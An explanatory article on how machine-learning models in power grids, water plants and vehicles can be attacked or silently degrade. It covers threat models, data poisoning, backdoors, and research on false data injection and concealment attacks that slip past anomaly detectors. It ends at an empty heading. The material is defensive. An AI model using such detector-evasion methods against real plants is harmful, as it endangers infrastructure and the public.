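# Protecting machine learning in power grids, water plants and other physical systems from attack and unnoticed failure

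## Where is machine learning used in power grids, water plants and similar systems?

A cyber-physical system is physical equipment that computers measure and control, such as a power grid, water-treatment plant, automated car or insulin pump. Engineers call the computers, controllers and networks that run this equipment operational technology (OT), as opposed to office computing. For most of its history, OT followed rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as closing a valve when a tank is full. Increasingly, it also contains machine-learning components, which are trained models together with their data inputs and software. These components forecast demand, flag faults, advise operators and in some places operate equipment.

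An attacker can mislead a machine learning model in one of these systems by altering the measurements it receives or the data used to train it. The model can also lose accuracy without an attack because the plant, the weather or the customers have changed since training. In both cases, the operators' screens may look normal. The harm depends on what the model is used for and on what stands between its output and the equipment.

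Researchers were already studying neural networks for load forecasting in 1990, according to *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024). Machine learning has since spread more widely. In a 2026 survey published by S&P Global, utilities and oil and gas companies reported some AI investment in 54% of general-purpose applications and expected to reach a further 35% within a year. Investment is a loose measure of use because it includes pilot projects as well as models in daily use.

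### From a sensor to an operator

A control loop keeps a physical quantity, such as the water level in a tank, close to a target called the set point. A sensor measures the level and sends it as an electrical signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer near the tank. The PLC compares the reading with the set point and sends a command to an actuator, such as a pump or a valve, which changes the level. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, a cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, which is often too fast for a person to take part.

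In a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, a central server collects copies of readings from many controllers, by cable, radio or satellite where the sites are far apart, and displays them to an operator. A database called the historian stores them. The operator can change a set point or take manual control, but relies on readings that have passed through a sensor, a controller, a network and a server. A model that takes its data from the historian relies on readings that have passed through the same steps.

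Engineers sort this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, uses the same levels to show where machine learning is used.

| Level | Equipment | Typical use of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps, breakers | Source of training data |
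| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or hold a safe state |
| 2 | SCADA servers and operator screens for one process | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and software agents, often working on exported plant data |

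### Models that advise

Forecasting is the oldest use of machine learning in these systems. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, so operators schedule power stations in advance using forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools in use at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which manages about 90% of the state's electric load. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much electricity will be used by large customers that can vary their demand. Every hour, both tools produce forecasts for the next two hours in five-minute steps, and for the next day and the next week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages the outputs of seven kinds of model, most of them built from decision trees, and a separate neural network adds a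 forecast for some extreme weather.

Staff consult these forecasts on an internal web platform, so the tools are only advisory. A bad forecast can still do damage, because people use it to decide which power stations to run. Forecasting is hardest in rare weather, when accuracy matters most and past data are scarcest. In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, demand peaked at 69 gigawatts, above the 67 gigawatts that counted as an extreme winter peak, according to figures presented in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025).

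An operator also needs to know the present state of the grid, but no utility measures every point. State estimation software calculates the voltage at each junction by combining the available readings with the equations of electrical flow. A trained model could speed up the calculation or cover places without sensors. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, mention generative models for this task only as a proposal, and their July 2025 list of commercial grid products has no entry for it. This suggests that state estimation with trained models is still mostly research. If utilities did adopt it, the output would inform operators and other software but not move equipment directly.

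Anomaly detectors are programs that learn or encode normal behaviour and raise an alarm when something departs from it. In 2025, ERCOT was developing one for its electricity market. Its staff check the real-time prices produced by the dispatch software, and they found that most price anomalies came from erroneous input data. They currently check with hand-written rules, which is slow and error-prone, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. The new tool combines statistical tests with trained models and points staff to the likely cause. These cases did not involve an attack, but data errors that go unnoticed for that long are an example of silent degradation, a loss of accuracy or integrity that raises no alarm.

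Other detectors monitor equipment or network traffic. Learning normal behaviour from data helps here because the controller's own program is often unavailable. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025) report in *SRLR* that several state-owned operators they dealt with classify PLC code as confidential and will not share it even with security contractors. The contractors may still record the readings that enter a controller and the commands that leave it. Most detectors only raise an alert, but some can lead to further action. Stewart and colleagues write that in California, a model that flags a high fire risk near a power line can trigger a shutdown of the line.

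Control rooms have begun to use language models as assistants. The California Independent System Operator, which oversees most of the state's grid, is piloting OATI Genie, a tool that extracts relevant facts from free-text outage reports and matches them with system data. Southern California Edison runs a chatbot, Project Orca, that answers network engineers' questions using the company's own manuals and data. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm dashboard for grid operators that runs on a local model, so the data can stay in the building. Alarms are a sensible target because ordinary weather can set off many of them, as Kroposki shows. All three tools are advisory, and government guidance states firmly that language models should not make safety decisions in operational technology (OT).

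In predictive maintenance, too, the model usually only advises. It estimates from sensor data which transformer or pump is close to failure, and a crew replaces it. In the best-documented American case, Entergy Louisiana applies a model to smart-meter data to find distribution transformers near failure, and the system also reroutes power and isolates faults automatically. Stewart and colleagues repeat the reported result of 536 outages prevented and over 48,000 outage minutes avoided, or about 90 minutes per outage. These figures depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the system, and they do not separate the effect of replacing transformers from that of automatic switching.

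### Models that act

Stewart and colleagues treat Entergy's system as one of the few successful cases of closed-loop operation on the grid, where software carries out its own decisions. Other utilities remain cautious. Researchers have studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for balancing generation, dispatching batteries and switching lines. A badly trained model could push voltage or line loading past its limits, so training takes place in a simulator instead of on a live grid. The value of that training depends on how closely the simulator matches the real network, and a close match is known to be difficult to achieve. In one compromise, a neural network quickly proposes an action and a conventional physics calculation checks it before it is carried out.

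Itron, a maker of smart meters, announced in March 2025 that it would add NVIDIA processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid. The devices themselves could then run forecasting, voltage adjustment and fault detection, but the announcement is not evidence that meters already control voltage this way.

Models have much more authority in vehicles. In an automated car, trained networks perform perception, which means turning signals from cameras, radar and laser rangefinders into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning software then steers and brakes based on that list. Perception doesn't control the wheels directly, but the car will not brake for a pedestrian missing from the list. A driver can sometimes intervene, but a driverless taxi has nobody on board to do so. Power companies use perception in a more modest role. For example,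 Stewart and colleagues' list of commercial systems for 2025 includes one from the company Pano that monitors hot spots for possible wildfires and alerts people to them.

An operator who has accepted a model's recommendation every day for a year may stop checking it, so a model meant only to advise can end up determining what the plant does. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff can also lose the skill to run the plant by hand. Many operators did not build the models they use. Large utilities can test several tools on their own testbeds, while smaller ones tend to buy a finished product with the model already inside and have little power to ask for changes.

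### Why a plant differs from an office

A plant that loses control of a process can injure people, release chemicals or wreck machinery, whereas an office that loses its network loses working hours. Failures can also spread to other systems. In NIST's example, a fault in the microwave links of a power company's SCADA system means operators can no longer monitor the grid. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance grows into a blackout that also stops water treatment and gas pipelines.

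Keeping the process running is almost as important as safety. An office technician can simply restart a faulty server, but in a plant a restart may halt production, and engineers often plan outages days or weeks ahead. Software updates also have to be planned, because both the vendor and the plant must test them before installation. It may therefore take a long time to install a retrained model, and operators can switch off a model to investigate a problem only if something else can do its job in the meantime.

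According to NIST, operational technology components typically last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. Many controllers have little spare memory or processing power, and some lack encryption, passwords or error logs. Adding a monitoring program to such a device can disturb its timing, and a service agreement may forbid it. Monitoring therefore often has to run on separate machines, using whatever data the old equipment provides.

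Labelled faults are scarce, too. A spam filter trains on millions of messages that users have marked, but a well-run plant produces years of normal data and only a handful of failures. Each failure is a little different, and often nobody records exactly when it began. Even ERCOT, which has vast archives, describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access, and calls fixing this a top priority. The shortage of labelled faults explains why so many detectors learn only what normal operation looks like, and it also makes them hard to test.

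### How engineers score a detector

Many detectors calculate the difference between a model's prediction and a sensor's measurement, called the residual. For example, a model may predict a tank's level from the recent flow in and out. If it predicts 520 millimetres and the sensor reads 523, the residual is 3 millimetres. Noise means the residual is rarely zero, so engineers choose a threshold, say 10 millimetres, and the detector raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds it.

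Suppose engineers try this detector on 1,000 minutes of invented data, of which 20 contain a real fault or attack. An alarm in one of the other 980 minutes is a false alarm. A bad minute without an alarm is a missed detection. Here is how the scores might change with a higher threshold:

| Threshold | Alarms | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed minutes | Missed-detection rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
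| 10 mm | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 25% | 0.67 |
| 15 mm | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 50% | 0.63 |

The F1 score combines two shares. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 15 of 25 or 0.60 in the first row. Recall is the share of bad minutes that the detector catches, 15 of 20 or 0.75. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.90 / 1.35, or 0.67. A perfect detector scores 1. Plain accuracy would be useless here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 98% of the minutes.

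The F1 score can also mislead. It barely changes between the two rows, while the share of bad minutes missed doubles, a difference that would matter to a plant manager who fears a burst tank. The score doesn't show how much work false alarms create for staff, either. Ten false alarms in 980 normal minutes is a rate of about 1%. At that rate, a detector that takes one reading per second would produce over 860 false alarms a day from a single sensor. The results depend, too, on whether researchers count minutes or attacks. If all 20 bad minutes belong to one attack, both settings caught it, and a researcher who counts attacks will report no misses.

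### The SWaT testbed

Researchers who want to compute such scores need recordings that mark exactly when the trouble started, and few utilities can or will supply them. The most familiar substitute comes from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant that treats about 19 litres of water a minute. iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, built it. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes the plant's six stages, which take in raw water, dose it with chemicals, filter it through fine membranes, remove chlorine with ultraviolet light, push it through reverse osmosis, and store the result. Each stage has its own PLC, and a SCADA workstation and a historian sit above them.

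In December 2015 the team ran the plant without a break for eleven days, seven of them normal and four with attacks. The historian recorded 51 sensors and actuators once a second, which produced 946,722 samples. A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. The team chose one that favored the attacker, assuming that the intruder already had access to the link between the controllers and the SCADA system and could alter the values passing over it. Because the researchers launched every attack themselves, they could log when each one started and ended.

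Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, 26 of which targeted a single point in a single stage. The dataset's page, iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41, so anyone comparing published scores needs to check how many attacks each one covers. The week of normal operation also comes in two versions. The second, which iTrust issued in 2018, leaves out the first half hour, when the plant was draining a tank. Later recordings, including a run of about 100 hours in 2023, mostly contain normal operation.

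SWaT is far smaller than a city's waterworks, and its labels must be interpreted carefully. One attack on a tank-level reading lasted twelve minutes, but the data took nearly two hours to settle. If a detector keeps raising alarms after the logged end of the attack, the scoring counts them as false even though the plant is still disturbed.

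## Who could interfere with these models, and at what points?

All the attacks in the SWaT recordings come from an intruder already inside the plant's network. A detector's score on them may not match its performance against an attacker who can reach only one sensor, or one who has spent months inside the vendor's network. A claim that a model is secure therefore needs a threat model that specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and patience.

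### The elements of a threat model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, sorts attackers' goals into three groups. An attacker may want to stop users from getting timely answers from the model (availability), make the model give answers that suit the attacker (integrity), or extract information about the training data or the model itself (privacy).

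Integrity attacks in a plant or on a grid can serve different ends. Someone stealing electricity wants to hide the theft by keeping the model from raising an alarm. A saboteur may want a false alarm, so that staff stop healthy equipment. A dishonest electricity trader might want to bias a decision, for example by making a demand forecast slightly too low.

An attacker may also want to wear down trust in a model. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, lists this as a separate technique. The attacker degrades the model's performance over time, and the owner wastes money trying to fix it and doing its work by hand. Control room staff might start ignoring the detector, and would then miss a real event.

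Researchers need to match their tests to the attacker's goal. A detector with a low missed-detection rate under attack is hard to hide from, but it could still be easy to set off falsely. Privacy matters in a plant as well. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that an operator who gathers plant data in one place for training creates a target, because stolen data could help an intruder plan more precise damage.

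Attackers' knowledge of a model ranges from full to none. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model's structure and settings. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's structure but not its trained parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumption very strong and say that researchers use it mainly to test a system against the worst case. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker needs only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

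That argument applies better to a cloud service than to a control room. A plant's detector usually has no public interface, so an outsider would have to enter the network before sending it anything. But a vendor may sell the same model to many utilities, and MITRE notes that an attacker can test an attack on one copy before using it against many devices. A small utility that keeps its own model secret gains little if the product is easy to obtain elsewhere. Knowing the process also matters. An attacker with a perfect copy of the model may still not know which valve is dangerous to open. A former employee may know that without knowing anything about the model.

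Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker may have. The attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs to the running model or the source code, or may be able to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction: the attacker can add or change training examples but cannot choose their labels. MITRE's catalogue also includes access to the physical surroundings where a sensor collects data. For example, researchers who put stickers on a road sign to mislead a vision system did not need to enter any network.

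An attacker's patience matters a great deal in a plant, though NIST's taxonomy does not list it under a separate heading. A false reading that shifts slowly resembles a sensor going out of calibration, while a sudden one stands out from the reading before it. An attacker who corrupts training data also has to wait until someone trains a model on it, which may take months where engineers plan updates around outages.

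Real attackers may not be very sophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods, such as cropping and blurring images, instead of mathematical optimisation. There is much less evidence about attacks on plants. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues write that the public knows very little about which attacks on models take place, and that confidentiality may keep some research unpublished. An operator therefore cannot estimate the likelihood of an attack from past cases, and has to decide how strong an attacker to plan for.

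### A threat model written out

In *AdaptoNet*, Elias, Rogers and colleagues (2026) study a neural network that detects power-line outages from voltage measurements, using simulated grids with 30 to 118 buses, the junctions where lines meet. Their attacker can reach only one region of the grid, and disconnects one line there and blocks measurements to hide the outage. They assume that the attacker does not invent false values, because producing values that obey the physics of the whole grid would take too much computation.

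When the attacker blocked 10% of the buses, the F1 score of a standard detector fell from 89–99% to below 12%. The drop was so large partly because the researchers handled missing data crudely, filling the gaps with zeros that looked the same as real zero readings in the network's input. Their own design also receives a list of which measurements are missing, and it scored above 81% with up to 20% of measurements blocked.

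The recovered score depends on the defender having the list of missing reports. Elias and colleagues argue that operators can usually compile it, since their communication systems show which reports have failed to arrive. An attacker who sent plausible false readings would leave no such gaps, so the score does not apply to false data injection, in which an attacker alters measurements so that the system acts on a false picture of its own state. The researchers leave that case to future work.

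### Integrity over a model's life

Different people can interfere with the same model at different times. Brink and colleagues map attacks onto a six-stage life cycle from ETSI, a European standards body: preparation, training, operation, input, output and improvement. For a plant, it helps to add supply as a stage, because the company that trains a model is often not the one that runs it. For example, a water utility might buy a detector to watch its storage tanks.

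**Data collection.** Data has integrity at this point if the stored readings match what happened in the tanks and any labels are right. The utility owns the sensors and the historian, but an integrator, a firm that assembles equipment from several vendors into a working system, may have set the units and scaling. Deliberately corrupting this data is called poisoning. An honest mistake can have a similar effect, for example if a week marked "normal" contains a fault that nobody noticed. Developers may also pay an outside service to label data, which gives people outside the utility and the vendor a chance to change it.

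**Training.** The data, code and settings that produce the model should be the ones the engineers approved. The vendor normally controls training and may run it on computers rented from a cloud provider. Someone with access could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on particular inputs. Vassilev and colleagues mostly describe backdoors that enter through doctored training examples, while Brink and colleagues define them as code added to the model. A utility that inspects only the training data would miss a backdoor added directly to the model.

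In a secure supply chain, the model file that reaches the plant is the one the vendor approved, and the vendor knows where its parts came from. Tracing those parts can be hard because developers often start from a public model and adapt it with a smaller private dataset. MITRE divides the supply chain into hardware, software, data and the model itself, with further entries for items such as the online stores from which companies download packaged software. The utility may never have heard of the people who control these parts. Some model files run code when a computer loads them, so a corrupted file can carry ordinary malware even if the model's predictions are accurate.

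During **deployment**, the model should receive true readings, in the right units and order, and its alarms should reach the operator unchanged. The utility and its integrator share control of this stage. Evasion happens here, when an attacker alters the running model's inputs so that it gives a wrong answer. An intruder who can alter the operator's screen doesn't need to mislead the model, which is a good reason for ETSI's life cycle to include the output.

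When a model is retrained, the new data should describe the plant as it ought to run, and the new version should work at least as well as the old one. A detector that learns from recent operation is at particular risk, because if it fails to flag a slow leak, readings from the leaking tank may enter the next training set as normal behaviour. Responsibility is often divided at this stage, with the utility supplying data, the vendor retraining the model and a cloud provider storing both.

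*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes similar confusion inside companies. It summarises a workshop with representatives of government, research and five sectors, including water and energy. Participants said that no one executive was clearly responsible for AI risk, and one called it a "hot potato". Most often, companies shared the responsibility among several roles or gave it to an existing officer, typically the chief data officer. In a utility, that person may have no authority over the control room. The workshop was small, but its findings fit the life cycle above, in which no single party sees every stage.

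A defence at one stage can sometimes make up for weak control at another. Brink and colleagues give the example of several models voting on an answer, which makes the main model harder to copy and may also limit evasion and poisoning. They drew this from published research and did not test the defences in working systems.

### Three public classifications

NIST's taxonomy is most useful to people designing or reading experiments. It defines exact terms for the stage of an attack and for the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, so readers can properly compare two studies of "evasion". Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude accidental flaws, and they leave conventional attacks on the computers that host a model to other cybersecurity taxonomies. They also warn that many defences are based on experience rather than proof, and that new attacks may defeat them.

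MITRE arranges ATLAS by the steps of an intrusion. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as reconnaissance, initial access, persistence and impact. It lists techniques for achieving each aim. A security team can use these to trace how an intruder might move from a stolen password to a model's training data.

MITRE also labels each technique by maturity. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked against a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Model evasion and training-data poisoning are both labeled "realized", access through the physical environment is "demonstrated", and compromise of the hardware supply chain is only "feasible". These labels cover AI systems of every kind, so a "realized" technique has not necessarily been used against a power grid.

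*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from a project that expanded ATLAS's coverage of language models and software agents. The 16 organisations thanked in it include several banks and the industrial manufacturer Siemens, but no electricity or water utility. Updates now come out monthly, which helps companies that use chatbots more than those concerned about physical equipment such as pressure sensors.

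The US Department of Energy's 2024 report on AI in critical energy infrastructure divides the risks into four broader categories: unintentional failures, adversarial attacks on AI, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. Hostile uses include an attacker using AI to plan or carry out an attack on an energy company, even one that has no models. Crichton and colleagues note that the report did not specify whether AI for controlling energy infrastructure meant generative models or older kinds. This makes the report less useful for choosing a defence, since a chatbot and a load forecaster fail in different ways.

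If a worn sensor corrupts a detector's training data, the Department of Energy would count this as an unintentional failure. NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS don't cover it because there is no attacker. If someone tampers with the readings on purpose, all three apply. An operator who doesn't yet know the cause needs the Department of Energy's broad categories first, and can turn to the more detailed ones in NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS once there are signs of an intruder.

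### Attacks on the process and attacks on the model

An attack on the process changes what the equipment does, for instance by sending a command to open a valve, and doesn't require any machine learning. An attack on the model changes a prediction, an alarm or a recommendation, and causes physical harm only if something else then goes wrong. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATT&CK, for conventional intrusions, and a plant that uses machine learning needs both catalogues. Part of ATT&CK covers industrial control systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release added details of the relevant equipment to the detection advice in that part.

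False data injection can belong to either group. A false tank level may mislead the PLC, which follows a fixed rule, into starting a pump, and it may also mislead a detector. A detector that protects the plant therefore gives an attacker another target. *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems* (Olowononi, Rawat and Liu) makes a related distinction between using machine learning to secure a system and securing the machine learning itself.

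How much a model error matters depends on what other equipment and people do with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 25% of dangerous rises in a tank's level, and that a separate float switch, which stops the pump when the tank is full, fails one time in a hundred. If the two fail independently, the share of dangerous rises that get past both is

0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025,

or one in 400. Now suppose that the backup is a software rule that reads the same level sensor as the detector. A false reading from that sensor can defeat both at once, and the share could then be as high as one in four. The detector is no worse than before, but the protection around it is up to 100 times weaker.

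Even the 25% missed-detection rate is unreliable against a deliberate attacker. Engineers usually measure such a rate on past or simulated events, but an attacker can look for the kinds of event that the detector misses and cause only those. The rate is also of little use for assessing models that control equipment. When a model adjusts a pump, its output changes the next reading it receives, so an error can build up over many cycles before anyone notices it.

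### When nobody knows the cause

Accidents can happen at every point where an attacker could interfere. A sensor can drift out of calibration during data collection, a technician can mislabel a fault before training, a vendor's update can change a unit of measurement, and retraining can teach the model to treat a leak as normal. Conditions can also change without anyone making a mistake. Engineers call this data drift when a model's inputs come to differ from its training data, and concept drift when the relation between the inputs and the correct answer changes.

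CISA and ASD's ACSC list manipulation in the same table as poor data, drift, false alarms and over-reliance on AI, and the effects they give overlap heavily. For example, manipulation and drift can both reduce safety and availability. An operator may first see either one as a slightly wrong forecast or a detector that has stopped raising alarms.

The uncertainty also affects who hears about the problem. Crichton and colleagues found that companies were unsure whether an event counted as a cyber incident, an AI incident, a safety incident or some combination of these. Channels exist for reporting cyber incidents, but it was unclear where to report a model failure that involved no intruder. If staff file every odd prediction as a maintenance problem, the security team may never look at it. It would be safer to treat the cause as unknown at first, keep the logs, and check the readings against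 equipment that doesn't depend on the model.

Only some parts of a threat model apply to accidents, because an accident has no goal. Engineers can still ask where the error entered, how long it has lasted and what it could affect. But they cannot assume that a malicious error will be as random as an accidental one, because an attacker can choose when to act and can alter several sensors at once.

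### Three systems compared

The table applies this scheme to typical versions of three systems. They differ most in how soon anyone can learn that the model was wrong. Comparing a load forecast with actual demand reveals the error within hours or days, but a detector that misses an attack gives the same output as it would if there were no attack.

| | Load forecaster | Water-plant anomaly detector | Vision system in an automated car |
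|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Expected demand for the coming hours or days | An alarm, or none | A list of objects with positions and speeds |
| Likely goal of an attacker | Bias decisions about power stations or prices | Hide an event, or cause false alarms until staff stop listening | Hide an object or make it look like another |
| Inputs open to interference | Weather feeds, meter data, the behaviour of large customers | Sensor readings on the plant's network | Anything the cameras can see on a public road |
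| Who usually controls training | Grid operator or forecasting company | Vendor or integrator, using the plant's data | Carmaker and its suppliers |
| Typical accidental cause | Rare weather, new kinds of demand | Worn sensor, replaced pump, new set point | Glare, fog, unfamiliar objects |
| When an error shows | When actual demand is known | Perhaps only after damage or an inspection | Within seconds, or not at all if nothing was in the way |
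| What can still prevent harm | Reserve power stations, operators' judgement | Separate safety switches, manual checks | Other sensors, emergency braking, a driver if there is one |

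## How far can false measurements mislead a running model?

Power engineers were checking for bad readings long before control rooms used trained models. They designed their test to catch broken meters, and it works less well against someone who alters readings on purpose. Many learned detectors have a similar weakness. How much this weakness matters depends mostly on how many readings an attacker can alter and how well the attacker understands the equipment.

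### How a grid operator checks its readings

State estimation, which calculates the voltages across a grid from the available readings, works best when there are more readings than unknowns. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the standard method. The software looks for the state of the grid that best fits all the readings at once, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It then calculates what each meter should have read in that state and subtracts the result from the actual reading. In a simplified, linear model of the grid, the residual is

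r = z − Hx̂,

where z is the list of readings, x̂ is the estimated state, and H is a table of numbers that describes how the lines connect and how easily each one carries power. The control centre raises an alarm if the overall size of r passes a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold from the known accuracy of the meters, so that ordinary noise sets off the alarm at a fixed rate, such as 1% of the time.

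For example, suppose one line brings 100 megawatts into a junction and two others carry away 60 and 40. Three meters measure these flows, but only two of the flows are unknown, because the incoming flow must equal the sum of the outgoing ones. If the incoming meter breaks and reads 106, no set of flows fits all three readings. If the meters are assumed to be equally accurate, the best fit is 104 megawatts in and 62 and 42 out, which leaves a residual of 2 megawatts at each meter. The squares of these residuals add up to 12. If each meter has a typical error of 1 megawatt, noise alone would push that sum above 6.6 only 1% of the time, so the alarm goes off.

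The three residuals are equally large, so the operator still can't tell which meter is broken. A real grid has more spare readings, so the software can remove the reading whose residual is largest after adjusting for the meter's accuracy, then repeat the calculation until the remaining readings pass. By 2009, researchers had also developed methods for handling several faulty readings that hide one another.

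### Errors that agree with one another

Liu and colleagues disproved the assumption behind all these methods that bad readings always make the residual larger. If someone changes several readings together, and the changes match a physically possible state of the grid, the residual stays exactly the same. In the junction example, the false readings would still balance, so the software would accept flows that do not exist.

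Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the grid's layout and electrical properties and can change readings before the control centre uses them. They acknowledge that this information is generally hard to obtain. But in simulations of a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, controlling ten meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one part of the estimated state.

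The 2009 study used only the linear model, which leaves out part of the physics, but later work has used the full equations. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) simulated consistent false readings on grids with 14 and 118 buses, and the residual test flagged them no more often than normal readings. This is partly because the same equations produced both the false readings and the test.

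One defence is to protect some of the meters so that nobody can alter their readings. In the junction example, one protected meter is not enough. If only the incoming reading of 100 megawatts is protected, the two outgoing readings could still be false and add up to 100. Two protected meters are enough, because the operator can calculate the third flow from the other two. In general, to rule out every set of false readings that fits the model, the operator must protect at least as many readings as there are unknowns. The linear model of the 300-bus grid has 299 unknowns, so the operator would have to protect at least 299 of the 1,122 meters, or about 27%. A utility that cannot afford this could protect the readings behind its most important decisions and accept some risk elsewhere.

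Learned detectors can fill part of this gap. A model trained on months of operation can flag a state that is physically possible but very unusual for the day and time, which the residual test cannot do. But many of these detectors also rely on residuals, which they calculate with a trained model instead of the grid equations. False readings that fit the patterns in the training data still produce a small residual.

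### Why attacks on image classifiers transfer poorly

Much of the early research on evasion involved images. Researchers changed a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but the classifier gave the wrong label. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the engineering association IEEE, explains why the same methods do badly on a power grid. With images, slightly stronger changes soon mislead the classifier and do little visible damage. When researchers tried the same method on a detector of false data injection, it rarely succeeded, and the residual grew with the size of the change, so the ordinary residual test caught the altered readings before the attack became effective.

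Researchers have since designed false readings that pass both the residual test and the learned detector. To be useful to an attacker, these readings must also still bias the operator's view of the grid in the intended way, whereas an altered photograph only has to be mislabeled. Some studies measure how much of the original effect survives with a score that is close to one when it does. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, this score generally falls as the false readings get better at avoiding detection.

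Attackers face similar limits in water plants. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, point out that an intruder at one pumping station may have no access to a reservoir several kilometres away. To avoid detection, the false readings must agree with the genuine readings from other sensors and with the same sensors' recent readings. The attacker may have only a second to produce each one before the next measurement is due.

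### Water-plant detectors

Erba and colleagues measured how much protection these limits give. They tested an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own inputs. Because it is trained only on data from normal operation, it reproduces normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the average squared difference between the readings and their reproductions exceeds a threshold that 99.5% of the training data stayed below.

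The team used two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated water network with 43 sensors, and WADI comes from a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore, where the detector used 82 sensors. The attacker was already inside the network between the controllers and the SCADA system and wanted to hide a physical disturbance. The table gives the detector's recall, counted in time steps.

| What the attacker could do | BATADAL | WADI |
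|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Alter all readings, with full knowledge of the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Alter all readings, without that knowledge | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Alter one controller's readings, with full knowledge of the detector | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Alter one controller's readings and see all others, without that knowledge | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Alter and see only one controller's readings, without that knowledge | 0.39 | 0.45 |

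Even before the attacker tried to hide, the detector missed 40% of the attacked time steps on BATADAL and 32% on WADI. On WADI, a knowledgeable attacker who altered just 4 of the 82 readings raised the missed-detection rate to 88%. Keeping the detector secret helped on WADI but made no difference on BATADAL, the simulated network. Limiting the attacker to one controller helped in most of the comparisons, but never enough to bring the missed-detection rate back to its original level.

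Replaying old recordings is a crude way to hide an attack, and the links between sensors can expose it. On the simulated network, an attacker who replayed recordings on some of the sensors set off more alarms than one who hid nothing, unless the attacker controlled nearly all the sensors. On WADI, partial replay sometimes lowered the detector's recall, so an operator can't rely on this protection in every plant.

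The team also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and caused five physical disturbances. The detector caught four when the team did not try to hide them, and none when the team altered the readings. Five events is a small sample, and in this trial the attacker could alter every reading. The detector raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours of normal operation.

Using a different kind of neural network doesn't solve the problem. Attacks that Erba and colleagues prepared without knowledge of the detector also worked on two other designs, including an LSTM, a network with a memory for sequences. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) also uses the SWaT recordings to examine the vulnerability of an LSTM, chosen because it detects ordinary attacks well. A high score on recorded attacks is therefore poor evidence that a detector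 can resist an attacker trying to avoid it.

The most direct defence is to authenticate sensor signals, so that the receiving computer can verify that nobody has changed them on the way. Erba and colleagues expect this to stop attacks on the plant's network but also to interfere somewhat with normal operation, though they did not measure how much. Many older devices cannot support authentication. Authentication would also not stop an intruder who has taken over the historian or the computer that runs the detector, because the readings have already passed the check by the time they get there.

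### Forecasters and learned controllers

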